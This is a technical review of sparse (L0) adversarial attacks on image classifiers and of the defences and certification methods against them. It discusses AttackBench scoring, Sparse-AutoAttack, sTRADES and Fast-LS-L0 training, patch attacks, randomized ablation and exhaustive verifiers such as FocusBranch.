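PGD₀'s low scores may be partly due to how it was tested. Its search has to split the 2,000 passes among several budgets, as described above. The unit of distance may also matter, because AttackBench measures distance in channel values and runs attack code unaltered, whereas PGD₀ in its original form selects whole pixels. If nobody adapted it, each colour pixel it selected could count as three changes.

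Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all high-scoring attacks rescale the gradient, so that its raw size doesn't affect the step, and that none of the first-placed attacks keeps a fixed step size. σ-zero's ablation supports the finding on rescaling. The evidence on step size is mixed for L0, since Zhong and Liu saw no benefit from an adaptive step size in Sparse-PGD. Their test changed one part of one attack, so it is better evidence of cause than a comparison between attacks that differ in many ways, but the result may not apply beyond Sparse-PGD.

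### Broken code and missing attacks

Some attacks did badly, or never finished, because of their code. Cinà and colleagues report five programming errors and describe three of them. Two affect attacks that have an L0 version:

- The L0 version of FMN in the Foolbox library crashes while limiting the number of changes, because it tries to read beyond the end of a list.
- The original Brendel-Bethge code crashes unless every image in the batch has a misclassified starting point.
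- DeepFool in the TorchAttacks library fails on a batch if an image's label equals the number of classes.

Code that runs normally but returns a weak result is more dangerous than code that crashes, because a crash warns the user. The weak version of APGD described earlier is an example. Its code wasn't strictly wrong, but it used five random starts by default where the original used one, and the extra starts used up the allowed passes before the attack had tried smaller budgets. The same version might do much better without the 2,000-pass limit.

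The two working L0 implementations of FMN differed by at most three points on any CIFAR-10 model. The L0 ranking therefore depends much less on the choice of library than the L1 ranking does, but this is partly because there were so few L0 implementations to compare. On CIFAR-10, Cinà and colleagues ran 6 implementations for L0, covering only five attacks, compared with 21 for L1, 42 for L2 and 33 for L∞. The imbalance was smaller on ImageNet, with 6 for L0 and 9 or 10 for each of the other norms.

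(The reported total of 815 experiments is also puzzling. The implementations and models that Cinà and colleagues list for the two datasets add up to 510 and 140, or 650 in total.)

AttackBench's L0 ranking omits several of the strongest competing attacks. Sparse-RS is absent because AttackBench covers only gradient attacks, although Cinà and colleagues plan to add other kinds. The ranking also omits Sparse-PGD and BBadv, which is σ-zero's closest minimum-norm competitor on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

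### What a score of 99.8 means

The reference curve depends on the attacks used to build it. Cinà and colleagues emphasise that AttackBench combines more than 100 attacks, but that total covers all four norms. For L0, σ-zero's score of 99.8 means that FMN, VFGA, PGD₀ and PDPGD almost never found a smaller perturbation than it did. The true minimum is unknown, so the score doesn't show that σ-zero is within 0.2% of it.

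A new attack can lower every existing score. In the example with areas of 20 and 30, suppose the reference consists entirely of σ-zero's results, so that σ-zero scores 1. If someone adds an attack with an area of 12 and K stays at 100, σ-zero's score drops to 70/78, or 0.897, and the weaker attack's drops from 0.857 to 0.769, even though neither attack has changed. This can happen in practice, since with a budget of 24 values on C1, the random search in Sparse-RS broke some images that σ-zero could not.

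The score also depends on the hardest image in the test set, because that image determines K. Suppose one image in a set of 10,000 needs 1,000 changes, while all the others need at most 100. That image raises K from 100 to 1,000. The areas rise only from 20 to about 20.1 and from 30 to about 30.1, but the weaker attack's score jumps from 0.857 to 0.989. Cinà and colleagues intend the score to be more lenient on models that are harder to break. But a single unusual image is weak evidence of how hard a model is to break, and L0 distances can vary enormously between images. A fixed K for each dataset, or one based on the 99th percentile, would avoid this problem.

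Because of this, the gap between two scores isn't a good guide to how much better one attack is. The ranking of attacks on a single model is more reliable, since K and the reference are the same for all of them. It matches their ranking by average number of changes, where an image that needs more than K changes is counted as needing K.

AttackBench's limit of 2,000 passes is sensible for comparing how efficiently attacks search, but it is too low for the kind of test that a robustness benchmark would use. Sparse-AutoAttack can spend 50,000 passes on one image at one budget: 20,000 for each version of Sparse-PGD and 10,000 for Sparse-RS. AttackBench would stop it after 4% of those passes, during which it would also have to search for the smallest budget. An attack that ranks first under these conditions may not give the lowest robust accuracy when a tester can run it overnight.

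The choice of models matters even more for L0. The descriptions of AttackBench's nine models don't suggest that any were trained against L0 attacks. On the two L0-trained models above, FMN needed far fewer changes than σ-zero did with the default settings that AttackBench uses, so FMN would almost certainly outrank σ-zero on those models. AttackBench's ranking is therefore useful for picking an attack to test ordinary or L∞-trained models, but it may be misleading for the models that an L0 leaderboard would contain.

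AttackBench and σ-zero share three authors, but there's no sign that this distorted the measurements. Each attack ran with its default settings, and the code is public, so others can repeat the tests. Selection bias is a more realistic concern, because the people who chose the models, the pass limit and the competing attacks already knew how σ-zero behaved. An independent group might have included Sparse-RS or an L0-trained model from the start.

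Outsiders can change that by submitting results. AttackBench stores a fingerprint of each test image so that later entries use the same images. It can update all the scores without rerunning the older attacks. A developer shares a file containing the fingerprints, the number of passes, the running times and the sizes of the perturbations. Cinà and colleagues don't mention including the altered images, which a reader would need to confirm that each attack succeeded.

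There is little evidence that the L0 ranking has grown. In mid-2025, *Evaluating the Evaluators* described the leaderboard as continuously updated but still gave a total of 102 implementations. The AttackBench website gives the same total, along with the original nine models and 815 comparisons.

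## How robust are current models to sparse perturbations?

Ordinary image classifiers have almost no robustness to sparse perturbations, and models trained for other norms have little. The most robust CIFAR-10 model that Zhong and Liu tested classifies 61.7% of images correctly after Sparse-AutoAttack changes up to 20 pixels, but their patch tests, described below, show that the true figure is at most about 47%.

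### Scores by type of training

Zhong and Liu ran Sparse-AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 models at three budgets. The table gives accuracy in per cent, as a range where they tested several models of one type:

| Training | Models | Clean accuracy | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 93.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 4 | 84.6–92.4 | 22.6–25.0 | 11.3–13.0 | 5.3–6.7 |
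| L2 | 4 | 89.8–95.2 | 30.6–43.8 | 13.8–25.5 | 4.9–14.1 |
| L1 | 2 | 76.2–80.7 | 43.2–45.9 | 28.0–29.0 | 16.8–16.9 |
| L0, with PGD₀ | 2 | 77.5–90.0 | 13.9–15.1 | 5.6–7.1 | 2.4–4.5 |
| L0, sAT | 1 | 84.5 | 57.4 | 37.6 | 36.2 |
| L0, sTRADES | 1 | 89.8 | 71.6 | 63.7 | 61.7 |

In the L0 rows, each budget has its own model, and the clean accuracy is that of the 20-pixel model. These rows are therefore not curves for a single model, which may be why sAT loses so little between 15 and 20 pixels. (Zhong and Liu also found sAT's training fairly unstable.)

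The two models trained with PGD₀ had mainly learned to resist that weak attack. Among models trained for other norms, the L1 models did best at 20 pixels. Zhong and Liu suggest this is because L1 attacks already produce fairly sparse perturbations. But the L1 models are less accurate than sTRADES on clean images and less robust to sparse perturbations.

### A good L∞ score predicts little

RobustBench lists the L∞ robust accuracy of the four L∞ models in the table. Croce and colleagues report the same measure for four CIFAR-100 models that Zhong and Liu tested at 10 pixels. Models were matched across the sources by training method, network type and clean accuracy.

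| Main idea of the training method | Dataset | L∞ robust accuracy | Accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled loss function | CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 6.1 |
| Images from strong diffusion models | CIFAR-10 | 67.3 | 5.9 |
| Generated images | CIFAR-10 | 58.5 | 5.3 |
| Proxy distributions | CIFAR-10 | 55.5 | 6.7 |
| Decoupled loss function | CIFAR-100 | 39.2 | 6.1 |
| Images from strong diffusion models | CIFAR-100 | 38.8 | 8.0 |
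| Helper examples | CIFAR-100 | 28.9 | 8.5 |
| Data augmentation | CIFAR-100 | 28.5 | 11.6 |

The four CIFAR-10 models differ by 12 points in L∞ robustness but by only 1.4 points under sparse attack, where the model with the lowest L∞ score ranks first. On CIFAR-100, the sparse ranking is the exact reverse of the L∞ ranking. Four models per dataset are too few to establish that L∞ robustness harms L0 robustness, especially since the two models with the best L∞ scores on each dataset are also much larger networks. But a model's rank on the L∞ leaderboard is almost no help in choosing one to withstand sparse changes.

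L2 scores may be a better guide to sparse robustness, since the four L2 models rank in the same order on both measures except that the top two swap places. The model with 83.7% L2 robust accuracy keeps 10.2% under sparse attack, the one with 78.8% keeps 14.1%, the one with 76.2% keeps 7.2%, and the one with 74.4% keeps 4.9%.

### How sAT and sTRADES train

Zhong and Liu's models learn from images that Sparse-PGD has attacked. For each batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images, training works like this:

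1. Choose either the projected or the unprojected gradient at random.
2. Run Sparse-PGD for up to 20 steps, letting it change up to 120 pixels per image. Stop early on any image that the model misclassifies.
3. Update the model's parameters to reduce its loss on the results.

sAT uses the ordinary loss on the attacked images. sTRADES uses the loss from TRADES, an established adversarial training method:

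loss = cross-entropy on the clean image + β × (difference between the predictions for the clean and attacked images)

The first term trains the model to answer correctly. The second trains it to give the same answer before and after the attack, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. β sets the balance between the two terms.

The training budget of 120 pixels is six times the test budget. Zhong and Liu varied this and two other settings for sTRADES, then measured accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack at 20 pixels:

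| Setting | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Training budget of 20, 40 or 80 pixels | 34.0, 39.7, 54.5 |
| Training budget of 120 pixels | 61.7 |
| Training budget of 160 or 200 pixels | 60.2, 55.5 |
| Only the projected gradient | 41.5 |
| Only the unprojected gradient | 39.4 |
| Switching gradients every five epochs | 51.5 |
| New random scores after 3 or 20 unchanged steps, instead of 10 | 51.7, 60.0 |

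The larger budget probably helps because a training attack with only 20 steps often misses the most damaging pixels, and changing 120 pixels makes it more likely to include them. Choosing the gradient at random also exposes the model to more varied attacks and avoids running both versions on every batch.

The final settings are those that scored best under Sparse-AutoAttack. Tuning this way can favour models that happen to resist the attacks in the ensemble, so testing with an attack from outside it is particularly useful.

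### Why one attack step is not enough

The 20-step attack accounts for most of the computation in training. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu reduced the attack to one step. Accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack fell from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES.

The sAT result is an example of catastrophic overfitting. Under L∞ and L2, this usually happens because the one-step attack makes changes of the wrong size, so the model resists the full change but fails on a smaller one in the same direction. Zhong, Huang and Liu tested this explanation by scaling down the one-step perturbations. Their one-step sAT model, trained with a budget of 20 pixels, correctly classified 77.5% of clean images, 69.1% of images with the perturbation at a fifth of its full size, and 90.4% with it at full size. No size brought accuracy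 close to the 0.0% that Sparse-AutoAttack reached.

The perturbations that fool the model must therefore change other pixels. Zhong, Huang and Liu compared positions directly and found almost no overlap between the pixels chosen by the one-step attack and those chosen by Sparse-AutoAttack. This is plausible, because Sparse-PGD starts with random positions and has little chance to improve them in a single step. This mismatch also explains why several remedies developed for other norms left accuracy at or near zero.

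The model does better on images attacked in one step than on clean ones, probably because the attack uses the correct label. Its changes to the image can then indicate that label, and the model learns to use them.

A larger training budget covers more of the right positions, but it makes one-step training less stable. With a training budget of 120 pixels, clean accuracy fell to 32.5%, and accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack was still zero.

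### Is an uneven loss to blame?

Zhong, Huang and Liu trace the instability to the training loss, which they argue is much more uneven under L0 than under other norms. A small update to the parameters can make a completely different set of pixels the worst one to change. The gradient that guides training then changes abruptly. They prove a limit on this change:

‖g₁ − g₂‖ ≤ A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + B‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + 4C

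Here g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the training loss at parameters θ₁ and θ₂, and δ₁ and δ₂ are the worst perturbations for those parameters. A, B and C are constants that depend on the network. As θ₁ and θ₂ get closer, the first term on the right shrinks to zero, but the second term may stay large.

The budget limits how far apart the two perturbations can be. With the usual CIFAR-10 training budgets, the largest possible L2 distance between them is about 26.8 for L0 (120 pixels), 6.9 for L1, 3.5 for L∞ and 1.0 for L2. The paper instead measures distance by adding up the absolute differences. Its L1 limit should be 48 rather than 24, and its L2 limit about 55 rather than 1, but the L0 limit of 720 is still by far the largest.

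Zhong, Huang and Liu measured the unevenness by estimating the ten largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the parameters. Large eigenvalues mean the loss curves sharply in some directions. The eigenvalues grew with the L0 training budget, and even with a budget of one pixel they were larger than those for L1, L2 or L∞ training at the usual budgets.

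The paper also measured the distance between the training gradients produced by one-step and many-step attacks. The average was 15.8 for L0 with one pixel and less than 0.001 for each of the other norms. The paper calls this a difference of five orders of magnitude, but its figures give ratios of about 17,000 to 44,000, or slightly over four orders of magnitude.

These measurements support the claim that L0 training is less stable, but they don't establish the cause. With a one-pixel budget, two perturbations are at most 2.4 apart in L2, less than under L1 or L∞, so the proved limit can't explain why the one-pixel case had the most uneven loss. The comparison also used different models for each norm, and only the L0 models had suffered catastrophic overfitting, which may partly explain their uneven loss.

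Early stopping provides some further evidence. Without it, even 20-step sAT overfitted catastrophically at a training budget of 40 pixels, and its gradients became much larger. Early stopping prevented both problems, but it also changes which attacked images the model learns from, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothness either.

### What Fast-LS-L0 changes

Zhong, Huang and Liu's remedy, Fast-LS-L0, keeps the one-step attack and combines three existing techniques:

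- **Soft labels.** Instead of "100% cat", the target for an image might become "90% cat, 8% dog" and so on. Halfway through training, the method starts mixing the model's own predictions into the targets, with a weight of 0.1 for each new prediction.
- **A trade-off loss.** The model learns from clean and attacked images together, using the TRADES loss with β = 6.
- **Random sparse noise.** Before the attack, the method randomly changes some pixels, up to twice the training budget. This may help the attack to reach more positions.

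Zhong, Huang and Liu tested these techniques separately and together. "Plain trade-off" is a weighted average of the ordinary losses on clean and attacked images. In TRADES (T), the attack maximises cross-entropy, and in TRADES (F) it maximises the KL term. All the models used one-step training, and the scores are accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack at 20 pixels:

| Added technique | sAT | Plain trade-off | TRADES (T) | TRADES (F) |
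|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 2.6 | 31.0 | 55.4 |
| Noise | 0.3 | 17.5 | 46.9 | 55.9 |
| Soft labels | 29.3 | 30.3 | 61.4 | 59.4 |
| Both | 43.8 | 39.2 | 63.0 | 62.6 |

Soft labels made the biggest difference to sAT. The trade-off loss alone did little, which is consistent with the proved limit on gradient jumps. With the weight of 0.75 that Zhong, Huang and Liu gave to attacked images, the loss lowers that limit by only an eighth to a quarter.

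The smoothing explanation fits other results less well. Ordinary label smoothing, which gives every wrong class the same small share of the target, also counts as a soft label in their theorem, but a model trained with it scored 0.0%. TRADES (T) and TRADES (F) had almost the same Hessian eigenvalues, yet their scores without the other techniques differed by 24 points. So the content of the soft labels and the quality of the attack seem to matter at least as much as smoothness.

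The next table compares full training runs on one graphics processor. "Best gradient attack" is the lower of the accuracies under the two versions of Sparse-PGD:

| Model | Attack steps | Training time | Clean accuracy | Best gradient attack | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sAT | 20 | 5 h 16 min | 84.5 | 75.3 | 36.2 | 36.2 |
| sTRADES | 20 | 5 h 30 min | 89.8 | 81.7 | 61.8 | 61.7 |
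| sTRADES with soft labels and noise | 20 | 5 h 22 min | 82.2 | 72.2 | 66.1 | 65.5 |
| Fast-LS-L0 (T) | 1 | 50 min | 82.5 | 67.2 | 65.4 | 63.0 |
| Fast-LS-L0 (F) | 1 | 59 min | 82.6 | 64.6 | 64.1 | 62.6 |

Fast-LS-L0 scores 2.5 points less than the best 20-step model but takes less than a sixth of the time to train. Both models' scores varied by only about 0.7 points over three training runs. Compared with the original sTRADES, Fast-LS-L0 scores only 1.3 points more under attack and 7.3 points less on clean images.

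Fast-LS-L0 models also show much less gradient masking than sAT and sTRADES models, which may be the more important advantage. Gradient attacks come within two points of random search on the Fast-LS-L0 models. The full ensemble lowers the (T) model's score by 2.4 points compared with Sparse-RS alone, so the gradient attacks succeed on some images that random search misses. The (T) model's 63.0% therefore depends less on a single attack than sTRADES's 61.7% does.

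The choice of network can matter more than the training method. All the models in the table are small residual networks. Fast-LS-L0 reached 78.6% with ConvNeXt-T, a more recent convolutional network with a similar number of parameters, but 58.9% with Swin-T, a small vision transformer. Even without soft labels and noise, one-step sTRADES scored 71.0% on ConvNeXt-T. These scores come from Sparse-AutoAttack alone, so it would be worth testing the ConvNeXt-T model with other attacks before treating 78.6% as a record.

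### Larger images and traffic signs

On ImageNet-100, the attack can change up to 200 pixels, or 0.4% of a 224 × 224 image. Under Sparse-AutoAttack, an undefended model had 0.0% accuracy, a model trained with PGD₀ had 1.8%, and one trained with sAT had 61.2%. Zhong and Liu used 500 test images, so sampling error alone could move the sAT result by about four percentage points either way.

Zhong, Huang and Liu later raised the score to about 76% with 20-step sTRADES and 78% when they added soft labels and noise. Each of these runs took about 15 days on one GPU. Fast-LS-L0, which uses one-step training, reached about 72% in less than two days, a far larger time saving than on CIFAR-10.

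The traffic-sign results suggest that such scores depend heavily on image size. On Zhong and Liu's enlarged 224 × 224 signs, sAT kept 85.4% with a budget of 600 pixels, about 1.2% of the image. Zhong, Huang and Liu used the same dataset at 32 × 32 pixels with a budget of 12, also about 1.2% of the image, and sAT kept only 43.2%.

They attribute the lower score to the smaller search space, which makes random search more effective. The networks also differed, so the scores are not directly comparable. But an attacker who can change 600 pixels in the large image has more freedom, because changing 12 blocks of 7 × 7 pixels, roughly equivalent to changing 12 pixels in the small image, uses only 588. The 85.4% may therefore reflect the attack's difficulty with large images more than the model's robustness.

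At the smaller size, soft labels and noise raised 20-step sAT to 77.6%. Two versions of Fast-LS-L0 scored 63.2% and 67.8% after seven to nine minutes of training instead of about an hour. The gap between one-step and 20-step training can therefore be larger than it is on CIFAR-10.

### From scattered pixels to patches

Zhong and Liu also tested whether robustness to scattered pixels carries over to patches, using the patch version of Sparse-AutoAttack. The table gives the accuracy that each type of model kept:

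| Change allowed | Most pixels changed | Ordinary training | Trained on scattered pixels | Trained on this type of patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two 3 × 3 patches | 18 | 1.7 | 46.7 | 72.3 |
| CIFAR-10, one 5 × 5 patch | 25 | 1.7 | 26.7 | 55.9 |
| ImageNet-100, two 10 × 10 patches | 200 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 35.8 |

Training on scattered pixels gives some protection against patches, but much less than training on patches. Rows of pixels did less damage than patches. When the projected version of Sparse-PGD could change one row of a CIFAR-10 image, the L0-trained model kept 54.6% accuracy and a row-trained model kept 77.3%. Zhong and Liu did not report how patch-trained models perform against scattered pixels.

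These results also suggest that at least one of the scores for scattered pixels is too high. Two 3 × 3 patches change at most 18 pixels, so an attacker with a 20-pixel budget could make the same changes. The L0-trained CIFAR-10 model appears to be the sTRADES model from the first table, since it has the same network and clean accuracy. If so, its true robust accuracy at 20 pixels is at most 46.7%, and Sparse-AutoAttack overstated it by at least 15 points.

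On ImageNet-100, the gap is much larger. Two 10 × 10 patches, which use exactly the 200-pixel budget, reduce sAT's robust accuracy to 10.0%, compared with 61.2% under the scattered attack. Most of sAT's apparent robustness at that budget is therefore due to the scattered attack missing errors that exist. The patch attack probably finds them because it has fewer positions to choose from and adjusts pixel values in much smaller steps.

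Even the patch version of Sparse-AutoAttack is not always the strongest attack. With one 14 × 14 patch, it reduced the same ImageNet-100 model's accuracy to 14.6%, while LOAP, an older method that optimises a patch's location, reduced it to 10.2%. That patch covers 196 pixels, so it would also fit the L0 budget.

The first table therefore ranks models by upper bounds on robust accuracy, some much looser than others. sTRADES probably still beats the models trained for other norms, since even 46.7% is far above their scores. But its lead over sAT and the small differences between Fast-LS-L0 and its 20-step rivals are less certain, because the published comparisons don't include patch attacks on those models.

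### Who has checked the scores?

Zhong, Huang and Liu's group at City University of Hong Kong designed Sparse-PGD, assembled Sparse-AutoAttack, trained sAT, sTRADES and Fast-LS-L0, and measured the scores, so the scores still need an independent check. Nothing suggests that the group favoured its own models, and its own tests exposed the gradient masking and the weakness to patches.

The closest thing to one is the σ-zero team's test of two of the group's L0-trained CIFAR-10 models. σ-zero broke both easily once the team had adjusted the attack's settings. The test counted changed channel values, not pixels, so its results can't be converted exactly into accuracy at 20 pixels. Like the patch results, they suggest that the models are less robust than their Sparse-AutoAttack scores imply.

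Other defences try to detect attacked inputs instead of classifying them correctly. *USAD* (2026) presents a statistical detector and tests it against Sparse-PGD with budgets of 10, 20, 50 and 100 pixels. Its detection power, the probability of raising an alarm when the inputs are under attack, was 1.000 in nearly all sparse settings, with the false alarm rate under control.

This result can't be placed in the ranking, because a detector has no robust accuracy of its own. Sparse-PGD also targets only the classifier, not the detector. A harder test would use an attack optimized to fool both. It should also include random search, since Sparse-RS was the stronger attack on most of the L0-trained classifiers.

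## Can robustness to sparse changes be proved?

Attacks can only overstate robust accuracy, so a lower bound has to come from proofs. A model's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which someone has proved that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. Together, proofs and attacks bracket the true value:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

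If attacks break 43 of 100 images and proofs cover 52, robust accuracy is between 52% and 57%, and five images remain undecided.

Researchers can prove robustness to sparse changes either by building a classifier that makes proofs easy or by checking an ordinary network exhaustively. So far, exhaustive checking works only for small networks and changes to a few pixels.

### A vote among mostly hidden images

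Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, built a classifier that never looks at a whole image:

1. Choose r pixels at random and hide all the others.
2. Classify the result with a network that has learned from images hidden in the same way.
3. Repeat this for 10,000 random choices and return the label with the most votes, or abstain if the vote is too close.

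The network must distinguish a hidden pixel from a black one. Levine and Feizi therefore turn each grey value s into the pair (s, 1 − s), so that black is (0, 1) and white is (1, 0), and use (0, 0) for a hidden pixel. Another method from the same year filled the unused pixels with random colours, so its network had no sure way to distinguish them from real ones. Its median guarantee on MNIST was 4 pixels, compared with 8 for Levine and Feizi's randomized ablation.

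Suppose an attacker changes 8 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels and the classifier keeps 45 pixels in each copy. A copy that keeps none of the 8 is the same as before the attack, so its vote can't change. The guarantee depends on Δ, the chance that a copy keeps at least one changed pixel.

To find Δ, take the changed pixels one at a time. The first is among the 739 hidden pixels with probability 739/784. If it is, the second is among the remaining hidden pixels with probability 738/783, and so on down to 732/777 for the eighth. The product of these eight fractions is 0.622, so Δ is 1 − 0.622, or about 0.38. For d pixels, r kept and k changed, the general formula is

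Δ = 1 − C(d − k, r) / C(d, r)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

In the worst case, the attack switches every affected copy's vote from the correct label to the same wrong one. A label with a vote share of p before the attack therefore keeps at least p − Δ. If that is more than half, no other label can win. With Δ = 0.378, no change to 8 pixels can overturn a label that had more than 87.8% of the vote before the attack.

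The 87.8% refers to the vote over all possible choices of 45 pixels, which the 10,000 random copies only estimate. Levine and Feizi use a lower limit on the true share with 95% confidence, so the share in the sample has to be at least about 88.4%. Each certificate therefore has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. When they raised the confidence to 99.9% and used 100,000 copies, their median guarantees on MNIST and ImageNet stayed the same.

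A label with a smaller share can still qualify if the runner-up is far behind. If the correct label has 85% and the next has 5%, the attack can at worst change these shares to 47.2% and 42.8%. But to use the runner-up's share, the classifier has to estimate the shares of all the labels at once, which makes each estimate less precise.

### How many pixels to keep

The table shows results on MNIST for four choices of r. The second and third columns follow from the formula for 8 changed pixels. The median guarantee is the largest budget at which at least half of all test images have a certificate.

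| Pixels kept | Copies that include a changed pixel | Vote share needed | Clean accuracy | Median guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 55% | 32.3% | None |
| 20 | 19% | 69% | 90.3% | 3 pixels |
| 45 | 38% | 88% | 96.7% | 8 pixels |
| 100 | 67% | Impossible | 98.8% | 4 pixels |

If each copy keeps only 5 pixels, an attacker can hardly influence the vote, but the network can rarely recognise the digit. Keeping 100 pixels makes the network accurate, but two-thirds of the copies will then include at least one of 8 changed pixels. Even at the best setting, a unanimous vote can't guarantee robustness to more than 11 changed pixels, because over half of the copies would include at least one of 12.

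On CIFAR-10, the version that keeps 75 pixels has a median guarantee of 7 pixels and a clean accuracy of 78.3%, compared with 93.0% for an undefended network of the same type. By the formula, it can't guarantee any image beyond 9 pixels, so its certified accuracy is zero at the 20-pixel budget that Zhong and Liu use. Keeping 25 pixels makes a 20-pixel guarantee possible in principle, but the correct label would need about 89% of the vote, and the network classifies only 58% of 25-pixel copies correctly.

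The method can guarantee robustness to more changed pixels on ImageNet because the images are larger, with 50,176 pixels each. When it kept 1,000 of those pixels, the median guarantee on 400 test images covered changes to up to 16 pixels. Clean accuracy was 61.0%, about 15 percentage points below that of an ordinary network.

### The same model under attack

Levine and Feizi also attacked their best MNIST classifier with Pointwise, the label-only attack that restores changed values one at a time. The attack needed to change a median of 31 pixels, counting an abstention as a success. The certificates show that the median is at least 9, so the true median is between 9 and 31, assuming that the 275 attacked images are typical.

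The bracket is wide partly because the proof pessimistically assumes that a single changed pixel among the 45 always flips a copy's vote to the worst possible label. A network that has learned to classify images with missing pixels would often not change its vote this way. The attack is probably weak too, since Sparse-RS broke many more images than Pointwise did on the ABS models.

On Levine and Feizi's own model, an attack needed to change nearly four times as many pixels as the 8 their certificate covers. They describe the certificate as tight because 8 is close to the 9 pixels that Pointwise needed, but Pointwise was attacking a different, undefended network.

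### Stronger guarantees from votes

A guarantee based on votes is tight if proving a larger one would require knowing more about the network than its votes. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) derives an almost tight guarantee that a label stays among a classifier's few highest-ranked labels. On ImageNet, the method guaranteed that the correct label stayed in the top three for 69.2% of images when an attacker could change any 5 pixels. This test is more lenient than requiring the correct label to come first, so the figure isn't comparable with Levine and Feizi's.

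Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks*, divide the input features among several submodels that vote on the label. Each feature reaches only one submodel, so changing it can change at most one vote. Suppose 18 of 25 submodels vote for "cat", 5 for "dog" and 2 for other labels. Six changed features can move at most six votes from "cat" to "dog", which leaves "cat" ahead 12 to 11. A seventh could make "dog" win, so the prediction is guaranteed to hold for up to six changed features. The method uses no random sampling, so the guarantee has no sampling error.

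The same argument covers tampering with training data, because a corrupted feature affects only the submodel that learns from it. Hammoudeh and Lowd report larger guarantees than randomized ablation gives. They consider the method particularly useful when data comes from several suppliers, because one compromised supplier could falsify a few features in every record. That situation is closer to the earlier fraud example than to changing scattered pixels in a photograph.

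### Covering every set of pixels

To prove that an ordinary network is robust to changes in any k pixels, a verifier has to rule out a successful attack on every set of k pixels. An MNIST image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five. Calzone (Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen, 2023) avoids checking them one by one by verifying larger sets. If no change to a set of 50 pixels can change the network's classification, then no change to any five of those 50 can either.

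With seven pixels and k = 2, for example, there are 21 pairs, but these seven triples contain all of them:

{1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {1, 6, 7}, {2, 4, 6}, {2, 5, 7}, {3, 4, 7}, {3, 5, 6}

For each triple, a standard verifier lets each of the three pixels take any value from 0 to 1 and computes a lower bound on the correct label's lead over the others. If the bound is positive, the triple is safe. Otherwise, the triple may be vulnerable or the bound may be too loose, so Calzone splits the triple into smaller sets. If a set of k pixels still fails, a slower exact solver either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists.

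Using larger sets greatly reduces the number needed. Covering every five-pixel set on MNIST takes at least 1.15 million sets of 50 pixels, but the lower bound for sets of 200 pixels is 962, though real coverings need more. Larger sets also fail verification more often, so Calzone first tests random samples to estimate which sizes will be fastest. It handled budgets of up to five pixels, usually within minutes and in the hardest cases within a few hours.

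*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) made this faster with CoVerD, which starts from a covering whose sets differ in size. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) then improved the bound for each set. The standard bound allows all the pixels in a set to change at once, although the attacker can change only k of them.

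In the earlier example of a five-input linear classifier, the score is 3.3, and the individual inputs can lower it by at most 2.7, 1.6, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.4. With k = 1, the standard bound subtracts all five and gets −2.9, which is negative and so doesn't prove robustness. The new bound subtracts only the largest and gets 0.6, which proves that changing any one input cannot change the classification. For a neural network, the verifier bounds each ReLU unit above and below with straight lines and applies the same rule to the resulting linear formulas.

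Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen also tried a region based on the L1 norm. In high dimensions it has almost the same volume as the convex hull of the L0 ball, but it allows the entire change to fall on one pixel, pushing that pixel beyond its valid range. With k = 2, the bound for the linear example would subtract 2 × 2.7 = 5.4, although the largest possible drop is 2.7 + 1.6 = 4.3. In their tests with more than four changed pixels, the L1-based bound did worse than even the standard bound.

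Their own bound made CoVerD between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast on its hardest problems, but CoVerD still needs the coverings. When they applied the bound to whole images with a budget of one pixel, it proved nothing on any of the Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) or CIFAR-10 networks. Calzone had already settled the one-pixel case. One CIFAR-10 network classified 70 of 100 images correctly, and 61 of those 70 were safe against every one-pixel change, so its robust accuracy at k = 1 on those 100 images is exactly 61%.

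### Proofs up to six pixels

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) added another way to divide the problem. Its verifier can fix one changed pixel and let the other k − 1 be anywhere. If it proves this case safe, every set of k pixels that contains the fixed pixel is safe too. If, for example, this works for 700 of the 784 pixels, a successful attack could change only the other 84, which leaves 3,486 pairs to examine next instead of 306,936.

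With a limit of 30 minutes per image on four high-end graphics processors, FocusBranch proved robustness in 641 of 740 cases at five pixels, excluding images with a known adversarial example. CoVerD proved 375 with the improved bound and 100 without it. The new way of dividing the problem helps mainly on fully connected networks, where every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. On convolutional networks, FocusBranch almost always uses coverings, and most of its extra speed there comes from checking many sets in parallel.

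Deng and colleagues collected adversarial examples from σ-zero and from the verifiers, so their counts give lower and upper bounds on each network's robust accuracy. The table covers five of their 13 networks, with 100 images for each. Where it shows a single number, every image was either proved robust or has a known adversarial example.

| Network | Correct without attack | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 pixels | 6 pixels | Average time per proof, 6 pixels |
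|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| afc4 (MNIST, fully connected, trained for L0) | 99 | 89 | 85 | 70–73 | 49–61 | 54 s |
| afc1 (MNIST, fully connected, trained for L0) | 100 | 90 | 70–72 | 52–57 | 29–46 | 54 s |
| bfc1 (MNIST, fully connected) | 99 | 91 | 81–82 | 47–68 | 13–59 | 401 s |
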